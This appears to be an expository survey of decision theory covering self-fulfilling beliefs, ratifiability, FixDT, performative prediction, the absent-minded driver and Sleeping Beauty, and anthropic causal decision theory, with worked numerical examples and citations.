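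In Skyrms's account of deliberation, the man reaches 0.45 gradually. He calculates the expected utilities from his current beliefs, raises the probability of whichever act looks better than his current expectation, changes his beliefs about the appointment book to match, and calculates again. Skyrms calls such adjustments *seeking the good*. When the two acts look equally good, he has no reason to change his beliefs further.

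How fast he adjusts matters. Let $k$ be the size of his adjustment, so that his new probability is

$$p+k\,[U(\text{Aleppo})-U(\text{Damascus})]=p+k(9-20p).$$

If $k=0.02$ and he starts at 0.2, he moves steadily towards 0.45, through 0.3, 0.36 and 0.396. If $k=0.09$, he overshoots to 0.65, falls back to 0.29 and keeps approaching 0.45 from alternating sides. If $k=0.1$, he alternates between 0.2 and 0.7 forever. Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that continuous adjustment is sure to reach equilibrium in this problem, as is discrete adjustment if the steps shrink suitably over time.

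*Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* quotes James Joyce's reason for going through this process, which is the principle that people should act on their assessments of the options only if those assessments take into account all the freely available evidence about what their acts would cause. The man's inclination to go to Aleppo is freely available evidence about the book.

The principle helps with a well-known objection to causal decision theory. Andy Egan imagines Mary, who is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. A brain lesion makes people both more likely to shoot and more likely to miss. Suppose she would think the lesion 80% likely if she were sure to shoot and 20% likely if she were sure not to, and that a shooter misses exactly when she has the lesion. If Mary thinks she will shoot with probability $p$,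 shooting is worth $6-12p$ to her. She starts out with $p = 0.1$, so shooting is worth 4.8, more than not shooting. Egan concludes that causal decision theorists have to tell her to shoot, which most people find irrational.

Armendt replies that Egan applies advice based on the agent's old beliefs after her beliefs have changed. By the time she is 90% sure she will shoot, shooting is worth −4.8 and a causal decision theorist would tell her not to. This answers the charge that causal decision theorists must endorse shooting. But at the equilibrium of $p=0.5$ she is indifferent, whereas Egan's informants thought that shooting was plainly wrong.

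### What to do at the equilibrium

The man's equilibrium is a state of belief, and he still has to go somewhere. Armendt treats the equilibrium as a tie that the man may break either way. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is less sure what the end of deliberation amounts to. Skyrms sometimes writes as though being undecided just means having certain probabilities for one's own acts, but those probabilities don't explain how one of the acts comes about. And once the man notices which way he is about to break the tie, he again has a reason to do the opposite.

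Randomising may help. William Harper pointed out that in the version without a travel cost, choosing by a fair coin toss is ratifiable, although choosing either city outright is not. Randomising doesn't help in a version that Paul Weirich had described a year earlier, in which Death knows when someone randomises and finds him anyway. Armendt accepts that this restriction is artificial but warns against solving a problem by adding options to it.

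Arif Ahmed used the coin to argue against causal decision theory. In his version, which *Dicing with death* discusses, the man can pay a small fee to let a coin choose the city, and Death can't predict the toss. If the fee is 0.5, people who toss survive half the time and average 4 after the fee and any journey. People who pick a city themselves always die and average somewhere between −1 and 0. Yet a causal decision theorist at equilibrium values each city at 4.5 and tossing at 4, so they refuse to toss.

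*Death in Damascus* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar difficulty with Joyce. In the version without a travel cost, the man would pay $1 for a ticket that returns $11 if he survives. He gives himself an even chance of surviving in either city, so he values the ticket at $5.50. But Death's prediction is always right, so the ticket never pays out.

Both objections rely on the same feature of his beliefs. Given a perfect predictor, he is certain that he will die, but he evaluates each city as though he had about an even chance of surviving there. An evidential decision theorist expects to die in either city and stays in Damascus to save the cost of the journey. She would pay for Ahmed's coin and refuse Yudkowsky's ticket, which seems the better answer in both cases. Causal decision theorists can repeat their reply to Newcomb's problem, that the book is already written and the man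 is only asking what his acts would cause. That reply is harder to accept here because there is no dominant act.

Skyrms's work also limits how well the man can know himself. Suppose an agent knows that she will maximise expected utility once she has finished thinking, and knows what she would do after everything she might learn on the way. Skyrms proved that she must already be certain of choosing a ratifiable act. In Death in Damascus there isn't one, so nobody facing that problem can have this much self-knowledge. (In a game, players who have it, share the same probabilities and already know what they will do are in a Nash equilibrium.)

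A modeller can produce the same structure by accident. In *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, Dennis (2023) studies claims about how well an agent's strategy will do, such as "you are unlikely to be able to fix the engine". He interprets the instruction to maximise worst-case utility as the claim that the world is one of the worst for the agent's strategy. Suppose an agent believes this claim and has to guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1. If it is sure it will guess 0, it will believe the digit is 1. Dennis develops two formalisms for such claims, one resembling causal decision theory and the other evidential decision theory, and gives conditions under which they lead to the same results.

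### Choosing the best consistent belief

When there are several consistent beliefs, the agent needs some way to choose. Abram Demski describes one in *FixDT*, which is short for fixed-point decision theory, a name he credits to Scott Garrabrant. The agent starts with a belief map instead of a prior and settles on a probability distribution in accordance with two rules:

- The distribution must be a fixed point of the map, so that adopting it doesn't make it wrong.
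- Among the fixed points, the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility.

In the bank example, a newspaper that wanted to avoid a run would publish a forecast of 0. Choosing a belief for its consequences usually counts as wishful thinking, but the rules allow it only among beliefs that would come true if published.

An agent unsure which map is right can take a weighted average of several, as it would with ordinary hypotheses. If one map enforces "rain has probability 0.7" and another enforces "the match is cancelled exactly when it rains", the fixed points of their average satisfy both constraints. The weights don't matter unless the constraints conflict.

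Demski hoped that FixDT could replace ordinary decisions altogether. Suppose a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot is confident enough that the motor will turn on. "The motor is on" and "the motor is off" are then both consistent beliefs, and the robot acts by choosing one of them. Its designer wouldn't need a separate list of actions, because an action would be a part of the world that responds to the robot's probabilities.

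However, the robot would have to learn which parts of the world respond to its beliefs, and it sees only what happens after it adopts a belief, not what would have happened under another. Suppose the newspaper gives equal weight to the true map, $3p^2-2p^3$, and a false one, $(1+p)/2$, which always moves the probability of a bank failure halfway towards 1. The average of the two has only one fixed point, $p=1$, so the newspaper predicts failure, and the bank fails. Both maps give a failure probability of 1 at $p=1$, so their weights stay equal, and the newspaper never discovers that publishing 0 would have saved the bank.

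Demski compares this with a known weakness of decision markets, in which people bet on what would happen under each option and the organisation picks the one with the best forecast. Someone who bets heavily that an option would be a disaster can stop the organisation choosing it. The market then cancels the bet and returns the money, whether or not the prediction was right.

Another problem is that an agent can hope to learn only attracting fixed points, even if those are terrible and the repelling ones are excellent. If the newspaper intends to publish 0.5, a repelling fixed point, but publishes 0.51, banks in this position fail 51.5% of the time. The evidence then favours anyone who said the forecast was too low, and the forecasts drift towards 1. Near an attracting fixed point, the evidence favours anyone who says the forecast should move closer to it.

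Demski gives the example of a news network that forecasts bank runs honestly. When several forecasts would be accurate, it chooses the one with the fewest runs. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast, so its reporters keep raising their forecasts. The executives tell them to report 10% below their real estimates. This might slow the drift, but viewers can learn to add the 10% back, and the reported figures no longer match anyone's probabilities.

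A designer could also change how the world responds, by building a motor that shifts the robot's probabilities towards better outcomes before acting on them. This would make the good fixed points attractors. Demski objects that a motor able to tell which outcomes are better is itself making the decisions. He presents all this as reasons for pessimism, not as proof that FixDT can't work.

### Stable and optimal predictions

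Researchers in machine learning face the same problem when a model changes the data it will later learn from. Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues set out a framework for it in *Performative Prediction* (2020). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as a two-step loop in which a developer fits a model to the current data, and people's responses to the model then change the data.

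Let $x$ be the model's parameters, $D(x)$ the distribution of data that results from using it, and $\ell(x;z)$ the loss on an observation $z$. The framework separates two standards for a good model. A *stable* model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces:

$$x_S\in\arg\min_x E_{z\sim D(x_S)}[\ell(x;z)].$$

An *optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on its own data:

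$$x_O\in\arg\min_x E_{z\sim D(x)}[\ell(x;z)].$$

Stability is the analogue of Nash equilibrium, and optimality that of commitment.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss $\tfrac12x^2-xz$ in its proofs. For example, suppose a publisher prints $x$ thousand copies of a free magazine at a cost of $\tfrac12x^2$ and earns $z$ from advertisers for each thousand. The loss is then the negative of her profit. Suppose also that advertisers pay more per thousand copies when circulation is larger, with $z=1+0.25x$.

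If she takes the current rate as fixed, she does best by printing $x=z$. Starting from 0, she prints 1, then 1.25, then 1.3125, and approaches 1.333, where her loss is −0.89. Repeatedly picking the best response to the data that her last choice produced is called *retraining*. If she accounts for her effect on the rate, her loss is $0.25x^2-x$, which is lowest at $x=2$, where it is −1. But 2 is not stable, because the rate would then be 1.5, and a publisher who took that rate as fixed would cut the print run to 1.5.

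Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction*, divide any such improvement into *learning*, or doing better on the current data, and *steering*, or changing the data. When the publisher moves from 1.333 to 2, her loss at the old rate rises by 0.22, so she does worse on the current data. The higher rate then lowers her loss by 0.33, so the gain comes entirely from steering. Steering is harmless here, but a platform that recommends videos can also reduce its errors by making its users more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering with questions about the power of such companies.

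A developer can check whether a model is stable using only current data, by fitting a new model and seeing whether it does better. Checking whether a model is optimal is harder, because the current data don't show how people would respond to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that contradicts what they already believe.

Retraining doesn't always converge. If advertisers prefer exclusive magazines and $z=1-x$, the publisher prints 0, then 1, then 0 again, and never reaches the stable print run of 0.5. Perdomo and his colleagues found a condition that rules out such cycles. Let $L$ be how far the data can shift per unit change in the model, $\beta$ how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss, and $\alpha$ the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between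 any two starting points by at most

$$\rho=\frac{L\beta}{\alpha}.$$

If $\rho<1$, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it. With $z=1+0.25x$, $\rho$ is 0.25, so the publisher's distance from 1.333 shrinks to a quarter with each retraining. With $z=1-x$, $\rho$ is 1, so the guarantee does not apply.

### When the stable prediction is the worst one

Stable and optimal models are close together if people respond only weakly to the model, but otherwise they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the highest loss, by an arbitrarily large margin, when each model is judged on the data that results from deploying it.

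Suppose an influential critic announces the probability $p$ that a play will survive its first month, and that the true probability is then $0.1+0.8p$. Score her by the squared error, $(y-p)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the play survives and 0 if it closes. Her expected error is

$$0.25-0.6(p-0.5)^2.$$

The only consistent forecast is 0.5, and it has the largest expected error, 0.25. If she announces 1, the play survives 90% of the time and her expected error is 0.1. Since $\rho$ is 0.8, retraining converges, moving her forecast from 0.9 to 0.82 to 0.756 and eventually to 0.5, the worst forecast available. Perdomo proved a similar result for calibration: a forecaster can pass every test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

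Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting her true probability. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* points out that this no longer holds if she can affect the outcome. The critic scores better by announcing 1, although she knows the probability is then only 0.9, because an extreme forecast makes the outcome easier to predict. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider an AI system that answers questions about the future, and show how training that ignores the system's influence on the outcome leads it to consistent forecasts. Trained this way, the critic would announce 0.5. Which forecast is better depends on whether the audience wants one it can take at face value or an outcome that is easier to predict.

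### How hard stable models are to find

A stable model is easy to find when there is a single parameter and the response is continuous. Halving an interval in which $f(p)-p$ changes sign twenty times locates the fixed point to within a millionth of the interval's original length. This method doesn't extend to models with many parameters, and until 2026 it was unclear whether any efficient method existed once $\rho$ exceeded 1.

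Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete for $\rho$ just above 1. PPAD-complete problems, which include computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, always have a solution but no known efficient method for finding it. The result holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model.

The core of the argument is short. Take any continuous map $T$ whose fixed point is hard to find, use the publisher's loss, and let the data respond according to

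$$z=(1-\lambda)x+\lambda T(x)$$

for some small $\lambda$. The best response to $z$ is $x=z$, so a model is stable exactly when $x=T(x)$. Making $\lambda$ smaller brings $\rho$ as close to 1 as one likes, at the price of requiring a more accurate solution. The closer $\rho$ is to 1, the more accuracy one must therefore demand before the problem becomes hard. Anagnostides and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for the case where $\rho$ exceeds 1 by a tiny amount relative to the accuracy required. Optimal models are no easier. Finding one is NP-hard in problems where people adjust their characteristics to get a better result from a classifier, and even a local optimum can be hard to compute.

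Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by letting the developer randomise over several models. They call a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. An algorithm has *no regret* if, over time, its average loss gets as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. They prove that picking at random among all the models such an algorithm has used gives an approximately stable mixture, however people respond, even if a small change in the model changes their response abruptly.

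In the school example, retraining under squared error on only the latest data alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1. If the forecaster instead predicts the average of all outcomes so far, starting from 0, the predictions go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and settle around one half. About half the pupils graduate, and no fixed prediction would have done noticeably better on those outcomes.

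A stable mixture is a weaker requirement than a consistent belief. The critic could toss a coin to decide whether to announce 0 or 1. Half the plays would survive, so any fixed forecast would have an expected error of at least 0.25 on the resulting data, compared with 0.1 for the mixture. The mixture is therefore stable, even though each probability the critic announces is off by 0.1.

Trying out many models on the public is expensive, and a large platform may be able to release only a few dozen a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduced the number of releases needed to roughly $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error, and showed that this can hardly be improved at high accuracy. Their algorithm finds mixtures that meet a slightly stricter standard of stability.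 If $\rho\le1$, the developer can average the parameters of the models in such a mixture to get a single model that is approximately stable. This works even at $\rho=1$, where the publisher's retraining cycled without settling.

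## Beliefs about where one is in the decision problem

An agent can also be uncertain about its own position in its plan. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the standard example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Piccione and Rubinstein call this *absentmindedness*, meaning that the agent can't tell apart two points on the same path.

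The driver has to follow the same rule at both exits. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but he can do better by tossing a biased coin at each exit. If he continues with probability $q$, his plan is worth

$$V(q)=4q(1-q)+q^2=4q-3q^2.$$

The driver's expected utility is highest at $q=2/3$, where it is 4/3. Randomising helps only because he is absentminded. If he weren't, expected utility would be linear in the probabilities used at any one decision point, so some strategy without randomising would do at least as well.

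### How likely it is that this is the first exit

Suppose the driver makes 900 trips and continues with probability 2/3. He reaches the first exit 900 times and the second 600 times, so 3/5 of the exits he sees are first exits. In general, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability $q$, which gives

$$P(\text{first exit})=\frac{1}{1+q}.$$

His belief therefore depends on his own strategy, which can't happen with perfect recall. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) defines perfect recall as a player having the same record of past observations and choices at all the points she can't tell apart. The driver doesn't meet this condition, because he has made no choices when he reaches the first exit but has continued once when he reaches the second. His strategy contributes a factor of 1 to the first exit and $q$ to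 the second, so it doesn't cancel as it did in the earlier proof, where it contributed the same factor to every possibility.

Ordinary forgetting can also make an agent's beliefs depend on her strategy. Someone who can't remember whether she locked her door should believe it is locked with the same probability that her strategy gave to locking it. According to *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025), any game without absentmindedness can be transformed so that players lose information only about their own past actions.

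Absentmindedness also makes Bayes' rule hard to apply. The door can't be both locked and unlocked, but a driver who reaches the second exit has also been at the first. The probabilities of reaching the two exits are 1 and $q$, which add up to more than 1. Dividing each by $1+q$ gives long-run frequencies, as in the 900 trips, rather than ordinary conditional probabilities. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that "being at the second exit" isn't a state in Savage's sense, because it depends on what the driver did at the first.

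### What he should do when he sees an exit

Suppose the driver planned to continue with probability 2/3, and now reaches an exit and reconsiders. Piccione and Rubinstein let him choose a new probability $r$ for this exit and any later one, while his belief stays at 3/5. The new rule is worth $4r-3r^2$ if he is at the first exit and $4-3r$ if he is at the second, so he maximises

$$\tfrac35(4r-3r^2)+\tfrac25(4-3r)=1.6+1.2r-1.8r^2.$$

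The best choice is $r=1/3$, which seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. So the driver wants to abandon the best plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit.

If he continued with probability 1/3, he should believe he is at the first exit with probability 3/4, and he would then prefer $r=1/2$. If he kept revising, he would approach 4/9, the only strategy he would not want to revise, which has an expected payoff of only 1.19 per trip.

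The driver could instead let his belief vary with the probability he is considering. He then maximises

$$\frac{1}{1+q}(4q-3q^2)+\frac{q}{1+q}(4-3q)=\frac{8q-6q^2}{1+q},$$

which is highest at $q=\sqrt{7/3}-1$, or about 0.53.

He could also treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed and choose only what to do at this one. If he expects to continue with probability $c$ at the other exit, the probability he assigns to being at the first is $1/(1+c)$. Exiting now is worth $4c/(1+c)$, and continuing is worth $(4-2c)/(1+c)$. Continuing is better if $c$ is below 2/3, and exiting is better if $c$ is above 2/3. At 2/3 both are worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan, and 2/3 is the only ratifiable choice.

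| What he holds fixed at the exit | Probability of continuing | Value as he sees it at the exit | Average value per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| His belief, at 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 0.53 | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| His belief and his behaviour at the other exit | 2/3 | 1.60 | 1.33 |

A strategy can seem better than another at the exit and still be worth less per trip. With $q=2/3$, 300 of the 900 trips end in the dangerous area, 200 at home and 400 at the motel, so the average payoff per trip is 4/3. But the driver sees two exits on trips that end at home or at the motel, and only one on trips that end in the dangerous area, so the average over the 1,500 exits he sees is 1.6. A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, points out that the calculation leading to 0.53 double counts the longer trips in this way.

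The calculation with a fixed belief double counts the effect of continuing at the second exit. Raising the probability of continuing at the first exit changes the value of a trip at a rate of $4-3q$, and raising it at the second changes it at a rate of $-3q$. The total is $4-6q$, which is zero at $q=2/3$. But a driver who thinks he is choosing for both exits counts the effect at the second exit twice, once in case he is at the first exit and once in case he is at the second. His total is $4-9q$, which is zero at $q=4/9$.

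Both mistakes come from using beliefs formed at an exit to evaluate a rule for both exits. A modeller can avoid them by evaluating a rule for the whole trip as of the start, or by evaluating a single act at an exit with the belief $1/(1+q)$.

### Whether there is a paradox

Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between two principles. One is that an agent needn't reconsider an optimal plan unless its information or preferences change, and the other is that it should always maximise expected utility given its current beliefs. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, and knows that he will reason the same way at the other. He should therefore hold his choice at the other exit fixed, which leads him to continue with probability 2/3.

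Piccione and Rubinstein had described this approach themselves and proved that an optimal plan always passes its test. But a plan can pass without being optimal. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three exits, where the first two pay 0, the third pays 10, and passing all three pays 1. The best plan is to continue with probability 20/27 at each exit, which has an expected payoff of 1.83. Always exiting also passes the test, because a driver who continued just once would exit at the next opportunity and still get 0.

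With two exits and no way to randomise, no strategy passes the test. A driver who always continues thinks he has an even chance of being at the second exit, so exiting seems worth 2. A driver who always exits knows he is at the first, so he would rather continue. Aumann and his colleagues didn't find this case particularly interesting, whereas Piccione and Rubinstein thought it showed the paradox in its strongest form. Board found in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* that even an optimal plan can fail the test if the agent's information doesn't divide its decision points into separate groups.

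Itzhak Gilboa turned the problem into a game between two agents with the same payoffs, in which chance decides which of them acts at the first exit. Neither agent acts twice, so the absentmindedness disappears. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each continues with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. The driver can't do this because he can't tell which of the two agents he is supposed to be.

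In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that anyone in the driver's position would think of himself as two independent people. They also asked why he should regard a change of mind as a single event when he will face the same circumstances again and reason the same way. They accepted that the paradox disappears under suitable assumptions, but saw no reason to treat those assumptions as the only correct ones.

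Piccione and Rubinstein offered a further test. A computer program calculates the driver's probability of continuing. At each exit, he can either accept the answer or replace the program with one that continues with some fixed probability from then on. If he assumes that he accepted the answer at any earlier exit, he will be happy to accept it over any replacement only if the answer is 4/9.

This argument against 2/3 is weaker than it looks, because the replacement gives the driver a new way to behave differently at the two exits. Suppose the program's answer is 2/3 and the replacement continues with probability 1/3. If he randomly chooses the replacement 10% of the time he is asked, his trips are worth 1.36 on average, which is more than 4/3. He should use the replacement occasionally, but that doesn't make 2/3 wrong when there is no replacement.

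### Halfers and thirders

Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the mistake is in the belief, and connects it with the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. *Thirders* say that when she wakes, she should assign probability 1/3 to heads, because over many repetitions a third of wakings follow heads. *Halfers* say 1/2, because she knew she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin.

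The belief $1/(1+q)$ corresponds to the thirder answer. A halfer would keep the original probability of each whole trip and split the probability of each two-exit trip equally between its exits. If $q=2/3$, the trip has a 1/3 chance of ending at the first exit and a 2/3 chance of passing it, so the halfer's probability of being at the first exit now is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. In general, it is $1-q/2$. Schwarz shows that the expected value at an exit is then $4q-3q^2$ for every $q$, the same as in the bar.

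The halfer avoids the conflict but has other problems. If he learned that he was at the first exit, he would have to assign probability 1/2 to exiting there, even though the coin he will toss to decide has a 1/3 chance of landing on "exit". Halfers can also lose money. Suppose that every time Sleeping Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails. As a halfer she accepts, but she wakes twice if the coin landed tails and loses both bets, so she loses 45 cents on average. Piccione and Rubinstein raised this objection to the halfer rule using a problem of the same form.

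Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, give an example that favours thirders on betting. A passenger who has no control over the car knows that it will leave the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. A ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start, the probability of passing both is 1/4, so a ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, the thirder probability is 1/3, so he buys a ticket at every exit he sees. This earns him $5 per trip on average, because he always has two tickets when he wins. His probability changed although he knew from the start that he would reach an exit.

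Schwarz's later paper *Lost memories and useless coins* combines halfer and thirder beliefs with evidential and causal decision theory, and finds that all four combinations give different solutions. A thirder who uses evidential decision theory continues with probability 0.53, because his choice at one exit is evidence of what he does at the other.

Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, defend 0.53 in another way. They divide the trip into two periods and combine each with the three possible destinations. Seeing an exit rules out one of the six combinations, the one where it is the second period and the driver has already left for the dangerous area. This gives him new information, and ordinary Bayesian updating on it leads him to $1/(1+q)$.

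They also show that any other belief makes him vulnerable to a *Dutch strategy*, a series of bets that he accepts one by one and that together guarantee him a loss. Suppose he continues with probability 1/2 and is a halfer. Before the trip, he accepts a bet that pays him 15 if he gets past the first exit and costs him 13 if he doesn't. At each exit, he accepts a second bet that costs him 10 if he gets past the first exit and pays him 11 if he doesn't. In total, he loses 5 if he gets past the first exit, because he makes the second bet twice, and 2 if he doesn't. A thirder would have refused the second bet.

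The argument supports the belief $1/(1+q)$ but not the choice of 0.53, since Aumann and his colleagues use the same belief and recommend 2/3. Milano and Perea also assume that the driver considers each bet separately, because he has no control over whether he accepts the other one. If he also considered his choice at each exit separately, he would arrive at 2/3. A driver who chooses 0.53 earns about 0.06 less per trip on average than one who chooses 2/3.

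In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz accepts that the driver's evaluation of his plan changes on the road, but argues that this gives the driver no reason to abandon it. The plan covers both exits, and he may already have passed one, so he is no longer evaluating something he can carry out in full.

### Choosing states that don't depend on the strategy

A modeller can avoid the problem by leaving the driver's position out of the states. Wei Dai represents the trip as a short computer program that takes two random numbers, one for each exit, and calculates the payoff from what the driver's strategy does with each number. The strategy doesn't affect the random numbers, so the same prior over them works for every strategy, and the best strategy continues for 2/3 of the possible numbers. The driver made the same evaluation in the bar. He can use it to decide what to do, but not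 to work out how likely he is to be at the first exit, which he would still need to know if someone offered him a bet there.

Milano and Perea give a different model that also restores strategy independence. Its states specify whether the driver will be absentminded at neither exit, only the first, only the second, or both, and he drives straight past any exit where he is absentminded. If he plans to exit, he gets home only if he misses the first and notices the second. Suppose this has probability 0.3 and missing both has probability 0.1. Planning to exit is then worth 4 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.3, compared with 1 for continuing. If he sees an exit, he can rule out missing both, and exiting is worth 1.2/0.9 = 1.33, so he keeps to his plan. The model is consistent, but it describes a driver who may fail to notice an exit, whereas Piccione and Rubinstein's driver notices every exit but doesn't know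 which one it is.

### Uncertainty about being the predictor's model

Neal's causal argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem assumed that the agent might be the predictor's simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* how far this idea extends. ("CDT" is causal decision theory, and "anthropics" here means beliefs about which observer one is.) Suppose a predictor with 75% accuracy works by tossing a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the opaque box at random. If it lands tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. A thirder gives equal probability to being the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, and the simulation. By causal standards, taking one box is then better by

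$$\tfrac13\times1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac23\times1{,}000\approx332{,}667.$$

In the general model, the agent chooses a strategy $\pi$, which may be randomised. The world then moves through a series of states, and in each state a *dependant* acts. A dependant is any part of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's strategy, such as a predictor, a twin or the agent herself. Dependant $j$ follows the strategy $F_j(\pi)$, where $F_j$ is its *dependence function*. If the dependant is an exact copy of the agent, or the driver at either exit, then $F_j(\pi)=\pi$. The best strategy is the one with the highest expected utility when the modeller conditions on $\pi$.

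Cooper and her colleagues let the agent think she might be any of the dependants. Her probability of being in a given state is proportional to the expected number of visits to it, multiplied by a weight $\rho_j$ for the dependant who acts there. Her act $a$ also needs translating into what that dependant does, which they write as a strategy $\tau_j(a)$. The weights and translations have to match the effect of a small shift from $\pi$ towards another strategy $\pi'$:

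$$F_j(\pi+\varepsilon(\pi'-\pi))=F_j(\pi)+\varepsilon\rho_j\Big[\sum_a\pi'(a)\tau_j(a)-F_j(\pi)\Big]+o(\varepsilon),$$

where $o(\varepsilon)$ is an error that becomes negligible compared with $\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

Their main theorem assumes that all the dependence functions are differentiable. A strategy is then ratifiable for a causal decision theorist with these beliefs exactly when expected utility has no positive slope in the direction of any act. An optimal strategy always meets this condition, so the causal decision theorist can always justify it. The driver is a special case, where the difference in expected utility between continuing and exiting was $(4-6c)/(1+c)$. This is the slope of $V$ at $c$ divided by the expected number of exits the driver reaches.

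In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to testify against the other. Experimenters wake Theodora twice to ask her, with no memory of the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability $p$, Theodora will stay silent each time with probability

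$$F(p)=\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3.$$

Suppose Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, and did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. There would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea would give probability 1/7 to being real. Three strategies would be ratifiable. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best of all and is worth 2.19. Never cooperating is worth 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst of all, worth 1.68. The theorem guarantees that the best strategy is ratifiable, but not that the agent will pick it.

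The dependants must also randomise independently each time they act, given their strategies, and the process must be certain to end. Cooper and her colleagues show that the independence condition is necessary. In some problems where the dependence functions jump, no reasonable beliefs about one's location always allow a causal decision theorist to choose the best strategy. A predictor who fills the box only for people certain to take one box would produce a jump of this kind.

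The result doesn't save a modeller any work. To find the weights, she needs to know the dependence functions, and with those she could calculate the best strategy directly. Many sets of weights satisfy the equation. The theorem shows that a causal decision theorist *could* defend the best strategy, but it gives her little reason to believe she might be her twin when nobody is simulating anyone.

### Computing strategies for forgetful agents

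Expected utility under imperfect recall is a polynomial in the strategy's probabilities, such as $4q-3q^2$ for the driver. Conversely, any problem of maximising a polynomial over such probabilities can be turned into a decision problem with imperfect recall. Finding even an approximately optimal strategy is therefore NP-hard.

Tewolde and colleagues instead search for strategies that pass Aumann, Hart and Perry's test, which are the points where no small change improves the polynomial to first order. They compared algorithms on 61 problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed on all but the tiny ones. *Regret matching*, which gives more probability to acts that would have done better in earlier rounds, was usually orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent and found strategies at least as good.

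Some of these problems model developers testing an AI agent in simulations before deploying it. The tests work only if the agent can't tell a simulation from the real world and doesn't remember earlier tests, so the agent is in the same position as the absentminded driver. Games without absentmindedness can be easier to solve, and *Simplifying imperfect recall games* identifies a new class of them that is solvable in polynomial time.

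## Putting strategies into the states of a game

In a game, one player's strategy is part of what the other players are uncertain about. A modeller therefore has to decide whether the states of the world should specify strategies. Specifying them lets players have beliefs about one another's strategies just as they do about the weather, but makes it harder to hold a player's beliefs fixed while she compares her options.

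### Beliefs in a standard Bayesian game

The usual model leaves strategies out. The economist John Harsanyi introduced it in 1967–68 for games in which players lack information about one another, such as an auction where no bidder knows how much the others value the item. Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, define a *Bayesian game* as a set of players, each with some available strategies, together with:

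- a set of states $\omega$, which cover everything relevant except the strategies
- a set of types for each player, with the state determining which type she is
- probabilities $p_i(\omega\mid t_i)$ that each type $t_i$ gives to the states, with every player certain of her own type
- a utility function for each player, which depends on the state and on everyone's strategies.

A *behaviour rule* $\beta_i$ assigns a strategy to each of player $i$'s types. If the other players follow the rules $\beta_{-i}$, strategy $s$ is worth

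$$\sum_\omega p_i(\omega\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(s,\beta_{-i}(t_{-i}(\omega)),\omega\big)$$

to type $t_i$. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, every type's strategy maximises this sum.

The definition of the game includes the probabilities $p_i(\omega\mid t_i)$ but not the players' strategies. A modeller can therefore assign any strategy to any type without changing that type's beliefs about the states, so strategy independence holds by construction. A player's prediction of what the others will do depends on their strategies but not on her own.

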